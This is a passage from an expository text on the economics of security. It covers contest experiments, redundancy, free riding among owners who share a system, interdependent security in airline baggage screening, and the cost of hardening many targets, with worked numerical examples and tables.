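|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the odds, 40 | 52% / 51% | 16.1 / 19.4 | 0% / 54% | 100% / 92% |
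| Share of the odds, 80 | 74% / 68% | 13.1 / 19.3 | 0% / 51% | 83% / 84% |
| Larger force wins, 40 | 40% / 33% | 20.0 / 24.4 | 100% / 89% | 100% / 87% |
| Larger force wins, 80 | 69% / 68% | 15.6 / 15.8 | 100% / 81% | 63% / 62% |

The models predicted the attackers' win rate to within about seven percentage points, and they predicted well how often defenders would cover everything or give up. But students on both sides spent more than predicted in every treatment, as people usually do in contest experiments. Under the first rule with the larger prize, defenders were predicted to break even but lost 14 tokens a round.

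Attackers under the first rule departed most clearly from the prediction. They should have struck all four targets every time, but did so in only 24 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 32 percent with the larger one. More than half the time they struck one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough. They acknowledge that the same habit could explain why attackers behaved almost exactly as predicted under the rule that the larger force wins, so that agreement is weak evidence that the students had worked out the equilibrium.

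Attackers who struck a single target earned only a little less than those who struck all four. Excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, the averages were 3.8 tokens for one target and 6.7 for four with the smaller prize, and 23.4 and 29.5 with the larger prize. The difference almost disappears when the overspenders are included. The players were also students competing for small sums, so their choices are weak evidence about terrorists or criminals, who choose their work and can learn from others' attempts.

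### Redundancy and separation

A defender can also change the structure of the system. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, a system's exposure replaces n in the formula for α. Each part in series adds 1 to the exposure, while a group of m parts in parallel adds only 1/m, because the attacker must beat the defender at every part of the group and the defender needs to protect just one, chosen at random. The paper gives the example of a network of 16 targets, with six in series and the other ten in two parallel groups of five, which has an exposure of 6.4. If the network is worth five times as much to the defender as a breach is to the attacker, it holds 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if all 16 targets were in series.

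Backups help in the simpler calculation too. If each of the 50 parts that are 99 percent secure has an equally secure backup, and the attacker strikes all 100, each pair fails one time in 10,000 and the system holds 99.5 percent of the time. Without backups, each part would have to be about 50 times less vulnerable for the system to do nearly as well.

A backup helps only to the extent that it can survive an attack that breaks the original. If an attacker who breaks a part can also break its backup one time in ten, the system holds 95 percent of the time. If the backup is an identical copy with the same flaw, the figure returns to 60.5 percent. Backups also protect only against destruction. If the owner wants to keep a document secret, every copy is another part whose breach reveals it.

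Separation can mean placing parts far apart or putting barriers between them. Hausken argues that this makes contests less decisive, so extra effort by either side matters less, and gives the trenches and machine guns of the First World War as an example. In the contest formula, both efforts are raised to a smaller power. If the defender outspends the attacker five to one at each of four parts in series, the system holds 85 percent of the time when the power is 2, 48 percent when it is 1 and 23 percent when it is 0.5. At fixed levels of effort, separation of this kind hurts a defender who outspends the attacker and helps one who is outspent.

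A defender can also separate parts so that a breach of one doesn't expose the rest. Suppose the 50-part system is worth 100, and the owner divides it into 50 compartments worth 2 each. An attacker who strikes them all still has a 39.5 percent chance of breaching at least one, but the expected loss falls from 39.5 to 1. Arce and colleagues similarly argue that a government does better to play down individual terrorist attacks and carry on with ordinary life, because publicizing each successful attack makes a single breach count as a total defeat.

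## Who pays when security depends on everyone's effort?

Hirshleifer's islanders each maintain their own stretch of dike, so nobody decides how safe the whole island will be. Hal Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats computer systems the same way. Their reliability depends on many people's effort, and all users benefit whether or not they contributed. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect people to free ride on it by leaving the work to others.

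The amount of free riding depends on how the separate efforts combine, and Hirshleifer compared three cases in 1983. Suppose a hospital and a clinic share a patient records system. If both pay people to monitor the network, protection depends on the sum of their efforts (summation). If each guards its own entrance and an intruder can reach every record through either one, protection depends on the lower effort (weakest link). If both run the same faulty software and each looks for a repair that the other can copy, protection depends only on the higher effort (best shot).

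### Two owners and three rules

The system is worth 10 to the hospital and 5 to the clinic. It stays secure with probability 1 − exp(−X), where X is their combined effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. An owner acting alone adds effort until its marginal benefit falls to 1, so the hospital would raise X to ln 10, or 2.30, and the clinic would raise it to ln 5, or 1.61.

Under summation, the hospital supplies 2.30 and the clinic supplies nothing, because 2.30 is already more than the clinic would choose on its own. Varian shows that the owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always supplies all the effort. The two owners together stand to lose 15, so their joint optimum is ln 15, or 2.71.

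In the weakest-link case, neither owner gains by exceeding the other's effort, so each matches the other up to the level it wants for itself. Any common level from 0 to 1.61 is therefore an equilibrium. Raising protection by one unit now costs 2, because both owners must add a unit, so the joint optimum is ln(15/2), or 2.01, for each owner.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to summation, with the hospital again supplying all the effort. That is one equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that there may be others. Suppose the clinic supplies 1.61. The hospital then gets an average benefit of 8 with no effort of its own. To get more protection, it would have to replace the clinic's effort instead of adding to it, and supplying 2.30 itself would leave it with a net benefit of only 6.70. The clinic can therefore end up supplying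 all the effort. This can't happen if the system is worth less than about 3.03 to the clinic, because the clinic would then supply so little that the hospital would prefer to do the work itself.

| Rule and equilibrium | Hospital's effort / clinic's effort | Chance that the system holds | Joint benefit minus cost | The same at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2.30 / 0 | 90% | 11.20 | 11.29 |
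| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.61 / 1.61 | 80% | 8.78 | 8.97 |
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0 / 0 | 0% | 0 | 8.97 |
| Best shot, hospital works | 2.30 / 0 | 90% | 11.20 | 11.29 |
| Best shot, clinic works | 0 / 1.61 | 80% | 10.39 | 11.29 |

With two owners, free riding under summation does little harm. The harm grows as owners are added, because the total effort stays the same while more people depend on it. Ten owners who each value the system at 10 would still supply a total effort of 2.30, and the system would hold 90 percent of the time. Their joint optimum is 4.61, at which it would hold 99 percent of the time.

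The owner who does the work may also not be the one who can do it most cheaply. If the clinic's cost were 0.6 per unit, the hospital would still supply everything because it would still have the higher ratio of benefit to cost, although the clinic could do the same work for 40 percent less.

Varian also finds that the order of moves matters. Under summation, if the hospital commits first, it does nothing, because the clinic will then supply 1.61 and the hospital will keep its 8. If the clinic commits first, the hospital supplies 2.30. Security is therefore highest when the owner with less to gain moves first. Under weakest link, moving in turn removes the bad equilibria, because whoever goes first can safely supply 1.61 and the other will match it.

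### Between the three rules

Cornes and Hartley cover the cases in between with one formula. For two owners with equal weights, the combined effort is X = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where x₁ and x₂ are their individual efforts. When ρ is 1, X is the average effort, which is the summation case on a different scale. X moves toward the lower effort as ρ falls and toward the higher one as ρ rises. Efforts of 1 and 4 combine to 1.6 when ρ is −1, 2.5 when it is 1 and 2.9 when it is 2.

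Cornes and Hartley prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, there is only one equilibrium when ρ is below 1, a case they call "weaker link". When ρ is above 1 ("better shot"), there are usually several.

As ρ falls, the single weaker-link equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium. Near the limit, the hospital and the clinic make almost equal efforts. An extra unit of effort from either one raises X by a fraction of a unit, and the two fractions add up to 1. The hospital stops adding effort when 10 exp(−X) times its fraction equals 1, and the clinic stops when 5 exp(−X) times its fraction equals 1. Leaving aside the case where both do nothing, both conditions hold only at X = 1.20, well short of the 1.61 in the best weakest-link equilibrium.

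The shortfall grows with the number of owners. Five owners who value the system at 10 apiece would each supply 0.69, and ten would supply nothing. Varian had concluded that the number of identical owners makes no difference under weakest link, because each supplies 2.30, which is also the joint optimum. That conclusion holds only if they settle on the best equilibrium.

### What people did in experiments

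*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules in the laboratory. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When players chose simultaneously by sealed bid, they made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal.

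David Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes the best-shot game. Two players chose contributions one after the other, and the larger contribution set the benefit that both received.

| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to the player who paid it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

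A player whose partner has contributed nothing does best by paying $3.28. If the partner has already paid $1.64, raising the benefit to $3.70 would cost $3.28 and bring only $1.75 more, so it's better to pay nothing. The first mover should therefore contribute nothing and collect $3.70, leaving the other player to pay $3.28 and net $0.42. Levine reports that players did roughly this.

Players in the earlier experiment did not know each other's payoffs, but because they alternated between moving first and second, they could work out that the payoffs were the same. In 1992 Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in one role for ten rounds. When players knew that they faced the same payoffs, no first mover contributed in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player still usually paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first mover paid in more than half of those pairs.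 Separate owners who know little about each other's stakes may therefore avoid duplicating work, but the work may fall to an owner who could have left it to another.

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002), a later experiment, found much weaker free riding under summation. In it, 126 students played 14 rounds in changing pairs. Theory predicted that one player would pay for everything in all three versions of the game. Over the last five rounds, that happened as predicted in 61 percent of best-shot games, 17 percent of summation games in which the players moved in turn, and 1 percent of summation games in which they moved at the same time. In the last version, the two players contributed almost equal amounts on average.

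Andreoni and colleagues argue that people depart from a lopsided equilibrium when an alternative is both fairer and better for the person the equilibrium disadvantages. Summation offers such an alternative because two people can split the cost, whereas under best shot the smaller contribution is wasted. However, the even split did not produce more of the public good. In the last five rounds, the average total when players moved simultaneously under summation was 7.2 units, below the predicted 9, and it was about the same under best shot.

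Gillet and Van Vugt report that in weakest-link games, pairs reached the efficient level and groups of three did fairly well, but results differed in larger groups. Cornes and Hartley likewise note that experiments have not supported the idea that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

### Which remedy fits which rule

Under summation, Varian proposes fining the owner who can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to the other owners' losses, so that it bears their losses as well as its own. If the hospital has to pay 5 whenever the system fails, it stands to lose 15 in total and supplies 2.71 units of effort. The fine can go to the clinic as compensation, which leaves the clinic no reason to make any effort, but it makes none at the joint optimum anyway. Varian warns that too generous a payment could tempt owners to seek harm.

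A subsidy that covers a third of the hospital's costs would also raise its effort to 2.71. The same subsidy to the clinic would have no effect, because the clinic would then want a total effort of 2.01, and the hospital already supplies more than that.

When security depends on the weakest link, the subsidy should go to the clinic. Raising both efforts from 1.61 to 2.01 would gain the hospital 0.26 but leave the clinic 0.07 worse off, so the clinic won't do it unaided. The hospital could offer to pay a third of the clinic's costs above 1.61. The clinic would then raise its effort to 2.01, and the hospital would pay 0.13, less than the 0.26 it gains. Subsidizing all of the clinic's effort at the same rate would cost the hospital 0.67, more than it would gain.

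Full compensation does harm in this case, because a clinic sure of getting its 5 back would leave its entrance unguarded and make the hospital's effort useless. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only an owner who falls short of it pays for the other's losses. With the standard at 2.01, an owner below it faces the whole loss of 15 and wants to do more, while an owner who has met it gains nothing by going further. A published standard also gives the owners a common level to aim at, which helps them avoid the bad equilibria.

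The same standard would waste money under best shot. If a regulator required both owners to supply 2.71, they would spend 5.42 on protection that either could provide for half as much. Appointing one provider and having the others pay it is better. Cornes and Hartley show that a payment can even benefit the person who makes it. In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is their own consumption multiplied by the amount of the public good. If one of them supplies the good alone, that person spends 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32. If the expected supplier instead gives 4 of income to the other, the recipient becomes the only one willing to supply the good and provides 6 units. The giver then gets a payoff of 24 and the recipient gets 36.

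A single provider can also save money when security depends on the weakest link. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks argues against Hirshleifer that an islander need not depend on his neighbor, because he can build a dike around his own land. If two people split a square island evenly, protecting each half separately takes five side-lengths of dike, four along the coast and one between the halves. A single provider for the whole island needs only the four along the coast.

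The hospital could similarly seal off its own records. If that raised its cost per unit by half, as the inner wall does, it would choose an effort of 1.90 and gain 5.65. It would prefer this whenever the clinic's effort was below about 1.14. The clinic's neglect can therefore harm the hospital only up to a limit set by the cost of separation.

### When the attacker looks for the lowest effort

A deliberate attacker can turn other rules for combining effort into the weakest-link rule. Suppose first that the records system faces an accident that is equally likely at the hospital's entrance or the clinic's. Each owner's effort then matters only half the time, so the hospital supplies 1.61 units of effort and the clinic 0.92. The hospital's entrance withstands 80 percent of accidents and the clinic's 60 percent, so the system survives 70 percent of the time.

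An attacker who can compare the entrances will choose the clinic's, and the system will hold only 60 percent of the time. If the clinic reacts first, it will raise its effort to 1.61, because that effort now counts every time. The system will then hold 80 percent of the time, which is better than it did against accidents. If the hospital reacts first, it will cut its effort to 0.92, because the extra is wasted. The clinic then has no reason to do more, since the attacker would move to the hospital's entrance.

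The case where an attacker can try both entrances, with independent chances of success, falls between summation and weakest link. In the best equilibrium, the hospital supplies an effort of 2.04 and the clinic 1.47, and the system stays secure 67 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent at the joint optimum.

Owners may also not know each other's security costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, a preliminary draft, give the example of two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look in the less guarded one. Each country holds back because its effort is wasted if the other finds security expensive and does little. Even the best equilibrium is therefore inefficient. For one distribution of costs, their formulas give an average protection level of 0.33, against 0.50 if both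 countries knew each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg find that the countries can reach the higher level by telling each other their exact costs before they act, and that honesty is in their interest. If secrecy lets them say only whether their situation is favorable, honest messages are no longer an equilibrium.

The attacker may also choose how hard to try. In Varian's model, the outcome then depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. Otherwise the defender has to defend as hard as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. Varian considers one defender, but the same comparison can be made at each entrance. An attacker who would gain 7 from a breach, at a cost of 1 per unit of effort, would give up at the hospital's entrance but keep attacking the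 clinic's. A subsidy covering 30 percent of the clinic's costs would raise its benefit-to-cost ratio from 5 to just over 7 and stop the attack. The attack stops abruptly because Varian assumes that one unit of attack cancels exactly one unit of defense. In the contest functions described earlier, where more effort only improves a side's odds, the subsidy would reduce the attacker's chances more gradually.

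## When does protecting one target endanger another?

The hospital and the clinic shared one system, so neither could lose from the other's effort, but owners of separate targets can help or harm each other. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may try the house next door, so the alarm protects its owner but puts the neighbor at greater risk. A sprinkler that puts out a fire in one apartment also protects the apartments around it. Owners who decide separately tend to spend too much when protection moves the attack to someone else (deflection) and too little when it keeps an attack from spreading.

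### The security race

Bier compares a single defender of two targets with two separate owners, each of whom pays for its own protection and cares only about its own loss. The separate owners spend more in total and are worse off. Bier calls this a "security race".

Suppose each owner would lose 10 in a successful attack, the hardening curve is exponential, and the attacker always strikes one of the two targets. As in the earlier example of hedging, the attacker's values for the targets are unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the targets are equally vulnerable, each has a 50 percent chance of being attacked. An owner who cuts its target's vulnerability by 1 percent makes an attack there 1 percent less likely to happen and 1 percent less likely to succeed if it does. The lower success rate reduces the owners' combined loss, but the lower chance of attack does not,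 because the attacker strikes the neighbor instead.

Each owner counts both gains and hardens its target until the vulnerability is 10 percent, which costs 2.30. A single defender of both targets would stop at 20 percent and spend 1.61 on each. Expected losses plus spending total 5.61 for the separate owners and 5.22 for the single defender.

The gap widens as targets are added. With ten owners, nine tenths of each owner's gain from a little more protection comes from diverting the attack to other targets. Each still spends 2.30, the same as a lone owner certain of an attack would spend.

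| Targets | Separate owners: total spending | Separate owners: spending plus expected loss | Single defender: total spending | Single defender: spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 5.61 | 3.22 | 5.22 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 3.47 | 8.47 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 230 | 231 | 0 | 10 |

One hundred owners spend 230 to reduce their combined expected loss from 10 to 1. None can safely stop, because the attacker would strike a lone unprotected owner about 90 percent of the time. Bier likewise reports, in a more general model, that as the number of identical targets grows, the separate owners' total spending can grow without bound, while a single defender does best to spend nothing.

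The waste is smaller if the attacker has an outside option, meaning something worthwhile to do instead of attacking. With enough protection in place, the attacker may then choose not to attack at all, which benefits every owner.

The race would also stop if each owner treated its chance of attack as fixed. In the example with two targets, an owner who assumed a 50 percent chance whatever it did would choose a vulnerability of 20 percent, as the single defender does. In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) reach a similar result for attackers who divide a fixed sum among identical targets, and conclude that owners should treat terrorism like earthquakes and ignore the attackers' response. Separate owners would therefore have the right incentives if they assumed fixed probabilities, an assumption that misleads a single defender, but no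 owner has a reason to do so.

A government may also act like a collection of separate owners. Bier notes that an agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risk it shifts to other kinds of transport, and that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk onto private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure. She also imagines a costly technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If attackers switch to buildings of 99 stories, the owners of the tallest buildings benefit and the public gains almost nothing. But if attackers want only a few famous buildings, protecting those reduces the total risk, and public money may be justified.

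### Contagion and airline baggage

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it came from Malta through Frankfurt to the Pan Am plane in London, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London. An airline could therefore screen every bag its own passengers checked and still lose a plane to a bag from another airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline baggage as its main example of a wider problem, in which the risk to one owner depends on what others do.

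In their model, each of two airlines decides whether to pay c for screening. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked itself, and a probability q of accepting a bomb that destroys one of the other airline's planes. A disaster costs the victim L, and a second bomb adds nothing to the loss. Screening stops bombs in the bags an airline checks itself but not in bags transferred from the other airline.

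If the other airline screens, an airline pays c if it screens and expects to lose pL if it does not. It therefore screens when c is less than pL. If the other airline does not screen, an airline pays c + qL with screening and pL + (1 − p)qL without. The condition becomes

c < pL(1 − q).

The factor 1 − q appears because screening saves nothing when a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

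Let p be 0.1, q be 0.2, the loss 1,000 and the cost of screening 90. Each airline's expected cost is then:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 90 | 290 |
| This airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If one airline screens, the other does too, because screening costs 90 and saves it 100. If one does not screen, neither does the other, because screening would then save it only 80. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and pay 90 each, and one in which neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

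If screening costs less than 80, each airline screens regardless of what the other does. If it costs between 100 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither screens although both would be better off if both did. A promise from one airline to screen is not enough to make the other screen, because each would still save money by not screening.

Two equilibria exist when the cost is between pL(1 − q) and pL, a range that is narrow when contagion is unlikely. In the example, the range is 20 percent of pL because q is 20 percent. If the chance of a transferred bomb were one in a million, the range would almost disappear and the prisoner's dilemma would be the main problem. Kunreuther and Heal chose their probabilities as illustrations and did not estimate them from airline records.

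The range can be much wider in a computer network, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. Let p and q both be 0.1 and the loss 1,000. An owner will then pay up to 100 for protection if everyone else has it. If nobody else does, it will pay only up to the following amounts:

| Number of owners | Airlines | Computers on one network |
|---|---|---|
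| 2 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 90.5 | 0.6 |

Adding airlines barely changes the limit, because a given bomb becomes less likely to reach any particular airline. As the number of computers grows, an owner's precaution becomes almost worthless unless others take it too, if it blocks outside attacks but not infections from inside the network. A precaution that stopped both would keep more of its value.

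Kunreuther and Heal see the same structure inside companies. One division's precautions are worth less if another division can bankrupt the whole firm. For example, a single trader in Singapore bankrupted Barings, a British bank.

### Tipping

When there are two equilibria, a few owners may be able to move all the others from the bad one to the good one. This is tipping, an idea that Kunreuther and Heal take from the economist Thomas Schelling.

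The table shows the expected saving to one more airline that begins screening when there are ten airlines, p is 0.1, q is 0.2, the loss is 1,000 and screening costs 90.

| Other airlines already screening | Saving from screening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 85.4 |
| 3 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 91.4 |
| 9 | 100 |

Once five airlines screen, the other five gain by joining. A government could persuade the first five to screen, one at a time, by paying each the difference between the 90 it pays to screen and its saving, for a total of about 23. All ten would then screen, and each would pay 90, compared with an expected loss of 265 when none screens.

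In Kunreuther and Heal's model, identical owners all make the same choice in any equilibrium. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) extends the analysis to owners who differ and gives conditions for tipping and for cascades, in which one owner's decision to protect leads the next to do the same. Suppose the ten airlines' costs are 81, 83, 85 and so on up to 99. The airline with the lowest cost screens even if no other does, because screening saves it 81.7. The next airline then saves 83.5 by screening, at a cost of 83, and this continues until all ten screen. If the lowest cost were 82, no airline would start screening.

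Deflection can also cause tipping toward a worse outcome. Suppose a burglar will rob one of ten identical houses of 1,000, choosing at random among those without a visible alarm. An alarm costs 110, so nobody buys one to avoid an expected loss of 100. If an insurance company then requires one household to install an alarm, the expected loss at each of the other nine rises to 111, and one of them buys an alarm. This raises the risk for the remaining eight, and eventually all ten households have alarms, at a total cost of 1,100 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

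Some kinds of contagion do not lead to tipping. Vaccination protects other people, as baggage screening does, but a vaccine also protects its recipient against infection from others. As more people get vaccinated, the rest have less need to. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that even among identical people, some will get vaccinated and others will not, so a campaign cannot rely on early recipients to draw in everyone else.

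### Visible and hidden precautions

A precaution against theft can help or harm other owners, depending largely on whether thieves can see it. In 1991, Steven Shavell compared the precautions that owners take against theft with those that would be best for society, and later work measured the effect of a hidden precaution.

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that the police can find the car if it is stolen. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so it doesn't make them less likely to steal a particular car that does. If it discourages theft in general, every car owner in the area benefits. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available while the rates of other crimes hardly changed, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation.

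*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, NBER's summary of the research, reports that theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. Other causes may account for part of each decline.

Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the social benefit of one more LoJack was 15 times its social cost, but that the people who installed it received less than 10 percent of that benefit. A buyer therefore got back at most about 1.5 times the cost of the device. Because much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing, owners will buy far fewer LoJacks than would be best for everyone.

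Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied the introduction of LoJack on a publicly known set of Ford models in some Mexican states. He found that it harmed other car owners when thieves could tell which cars had it. LoJack thus had opposite effects on other owners depending on whether thieves had this information.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani reach the same conclusion in their model of terrorism. If attackers know only the average level of protection, one owner's spending does not change how they divide their resources among targets, but it can still reduce those resources, for example by making the attackers' cause look less promising to sponsors. Each owner then has a reason to leave the spending to others.

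### People who move to safer places

Potential victims also respond to protection. In *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) model people who choose between a place that terrorists may attack and a safe but less convenient place. An attack harms everyone at the target and becomes more likely as more people gather there.

Suppose every resident of a city would lose 1,000 in an attack. The chance of an attack is 10 percent if everyone lives in the city and falls in proportion as people leave. Someone who lives in a safe town instead loses 40 in convenience. People move until the two places are equally attractive, which happens when 40 percent live in the city. The chance of attack is then 4 percent, and everyone loses 40 on average, either from the risk of attack or from the inconvenience.

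If the government spends money on security and halves the chance of attack at every population level, people move back until 80 percent live in the city. The chance of attack is then 4 percent again, and everyone still loses 40. In this example, the government has to cut the chance by more than 60 percent before anyone gains, because by that point everyone already lives in the city.

Keohane and Zeckhauser compare this to a widened highway that fills with new drivers until it is as slow as before. They suggest a tax on exposure, like a road toll, or a subsidy for people who stay away, such as telecommuters. In the example, once the government has halved the chance of attack, a charge of 20 for living in the city would keep its population at 40 percent. The average loss would fall from 40 to 32, not counting the charge, which the government could return to residents.

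The result is weaker if people differ in how much they mind moving, because those who strongly prefer the city would then gain from its protection. The result also requires attackers who are drawn to crowds. Keohane and Zeckhauser acknowledge that some terrorist groups bomb empty buildings at night or give warnings to limit casualties. A larger population would not increase the danger from such groups in the same way.

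### Matching the policy to the effect

| Effect of protection | What owners do when left alone | Policies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| It moves the attack to a neighbor | Spend too much | One decision-maker for all targets, a tax on visible protection, or insurance whose price does not reward it |
| It stops an attack from spreading | Spend too little | Fines, subsidies, binding rules, or an insurer that covers everyone and rewards protection |
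| It discourages attackers who cannot tell who has it | Spend too little | Subsidies for precautions that stay hidden |
| It attracts more people to the target | Too many people stay at the target | A charge for being there or a subsidy for staying away |

Under contagion, a fine can work without anyone paying it. In the example with two airlines and a screening cost of 90, a fine of just over 10 for not screening makes screening the better choice for each airline even if the other does not screen, so both screen. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect on their choices, but the government has to pay it. At a screening cost of 150, the fine would have to exceed 70.

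An industry association can also coordinate its members. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could require its members to screen bags, and that members could refuse transferred bags from airlines that did not. An airline that did not screen would then lose business, which gives it a reason to screen even when the direct saving alone would not justify it.

Liability is harder to use. In the example, an airline that had to pay for the damage its bags did elsewhere would screen at any cost up to 300 if the other airline already screened. But investigators needed many months to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am 103, and most cases would not justify such an effort.

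Deflection creates an unusual problem for the courts, because the owner who caused the harm is the one who took precautions. Lakdawalla and Talley, in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, find that an ideal liability system exists in theory. It often requires unlikely defendants to pay unlikely plaintiffs, so they doubt that courts could build it from existing law.

Insurance can correct either problem if one insurer covers all the owners. If two airlines have separate insurers and neither screens, an insurer would cut its client's premium by only 80 for screening, because the client would still be exposed to the other airline's bags. A single insurer could require both airlines to screen and cut each premium by 100 or more, since its expected payout would fall by 280 for each airline. Under deflection, a single insurer covering all the houses would see that an alarm on one had mostly moved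 the burglary to another, and would offer little or no discount. Bier makes a similar point about terrorism insurance for buildings, since an insurer bears a larger share of all the losses than a single owner does.

If protection is hard to observe, insurance can still reduce overspending. Insured owners have less reason to protect themselves, an effect economists call moral hazard and usually treat as a defect. Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue that governments can use it deliberately by subsidizing terrorism insurance, so that owners buy more insurance and less protection. In the security race example, suppose a policy covers half of each owner's loss of 10 for a premium that does not depend on protection. An owner who still stands to lose 5 chooses a vulnerability of 20 percent, as would a single defender of both targets. With ten owners, the policy would have to cover nine tenths of the loss.

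The same policy would do harm under contagion. If the policy covered half of an airline's loss, screening would save the airline at most 50, so no airline would pay 90 for it. A government that subsidizes insurance therefore needs to know which effect is stronger.

Many precautions have both effects. Kunreuther and Heal's model holds the probabilities p and q fixed, but a terrorist who learns that one airline screens its bags may send every bomb through the other. Suppose p and q are both 0.1 and the terrorist makes as many attempts as before, so both probabilities double at the unscreened airline. When neither airline screened, each expected to lose 190. Now the screened airline expects to lose 200 to transferred bags, so it would not screen alone even if screening were free. The other airline also expects to lose 200 and would pay up to that much to start screening, twice what it would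 have paid if the terrorist did not adapt. There are now two equilibria at any screening cost below 200, instead of only at costs between 90 and 100. A regulator should therefore require both airlines to start on the same day, because their combined expected loss is 400 while only one screens, compared with 380 when neither does.

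## What does it cost to harden everything?

A defender who owns every target cannot divert attacks to a neighbor, yet the single defender in the security race still stopped spending once there were ten targets. Hardening every target costs more as the number of targets grows, while the attacker strikes only one.

### One strike at N identical targets

Suppose N targets are each worth V to both sides. The attacker sees the defenses and strikes once. Hardening a target by x units lowers its vulnerability to exp(−x), and each unit costs c. The defender has no fixed budget and wants to minimize the sum of spending and expected loss.

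Hardening only some of the targets achieves nothing. If the defender protects 99 out of 100, the attacker strikes the hundredth, and the defender loses V as well as the money it spent. Bier gives the example of the Container Security Initiative, under which US officials arranged screening at the ports that shipped 80 percent of the containers entering the country. This might greatly improve security if attackers kept using the same ports, but it might achieve nothing if they could move to the other ports.

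The defender should therefore harden all the targets equally or none of them. Hardening them all by x leads to a total of

Ncx + V exp(−x).

Raising x costs Nc per unit and reduces the expected loss at a rate of V exp(−x). The two are equal when x = ln(V/(Nc)), so the defender stops there. Each target's vulnerability is then Nc/V, the expected loss is Nc, and the best total is

Nc(1 + ln(V/(Nc))).

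Once N reaches V/c, even the first bit of hardening costs at least as much as it saves. The defender should then harden nothing and accept the loss of V.

The table uses a hypothetical V of $1 billion and c of $1 million, which put the cutoff at 1,000 targets.

| Targets | Vulnerability of each | Total spending | Expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |
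| 10 | 1% | $46 million | $10 million | $56 million |
| 100 | 10% | $230 million | $100 million | $330 million |
| 368 | 37% | $368 million | $368 million | $736 million |
| 500 | 50% | $347 million | $500 million | $847 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Total spending peaks at 368 targets. Beyond that, safety is so expensive that the defender buys less of it, and at 500 targets defending saves only 15 percent of what the defender would lose by doing nothing.

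The cutoff depends on how effective the first dollars are. The reciprocal curve, 1/(1+x), starts with the same slope as the exponential one, so it has the same cutoff, but hardening works less well below that cutoff. With 100 targets, the defender spends $216 million and still expects to lose $316 million.

If a defense needs a minimum outlay to work, hardening everything stops being worthwhile at a smaller number of targets. Suppose a fence costs $2.3 million, has no effect until it is complete, and then reduces vulnerability to 10 percent, the same level the exponential curve gives for that money. Fencing every target saves $900 million in expected losses, so it is worthwhile only for up to about 390 targets. Secretly fencing only some of the sites does not help. If the attacker picks a site blindly, the cost and the saving both rise in proportion to the fraction fenced, so the best choice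 is still all or none.

### When the defender cannot tell the targets apart

The derivation assumed that the attacker didn't care which target it struck. Bier's attacker has preferences the defender cannot see, but the result still holds, as the security race illustrated. Because the targets look the same to the defender, each has a 1/N chance of being chosen. As N grows, that chance shrinks toward zero, while the cost of protecting a target stays about the same. Bier finds that, under reasonable conditions, a single defender stops protecting any targets once their number reaches some finite level.

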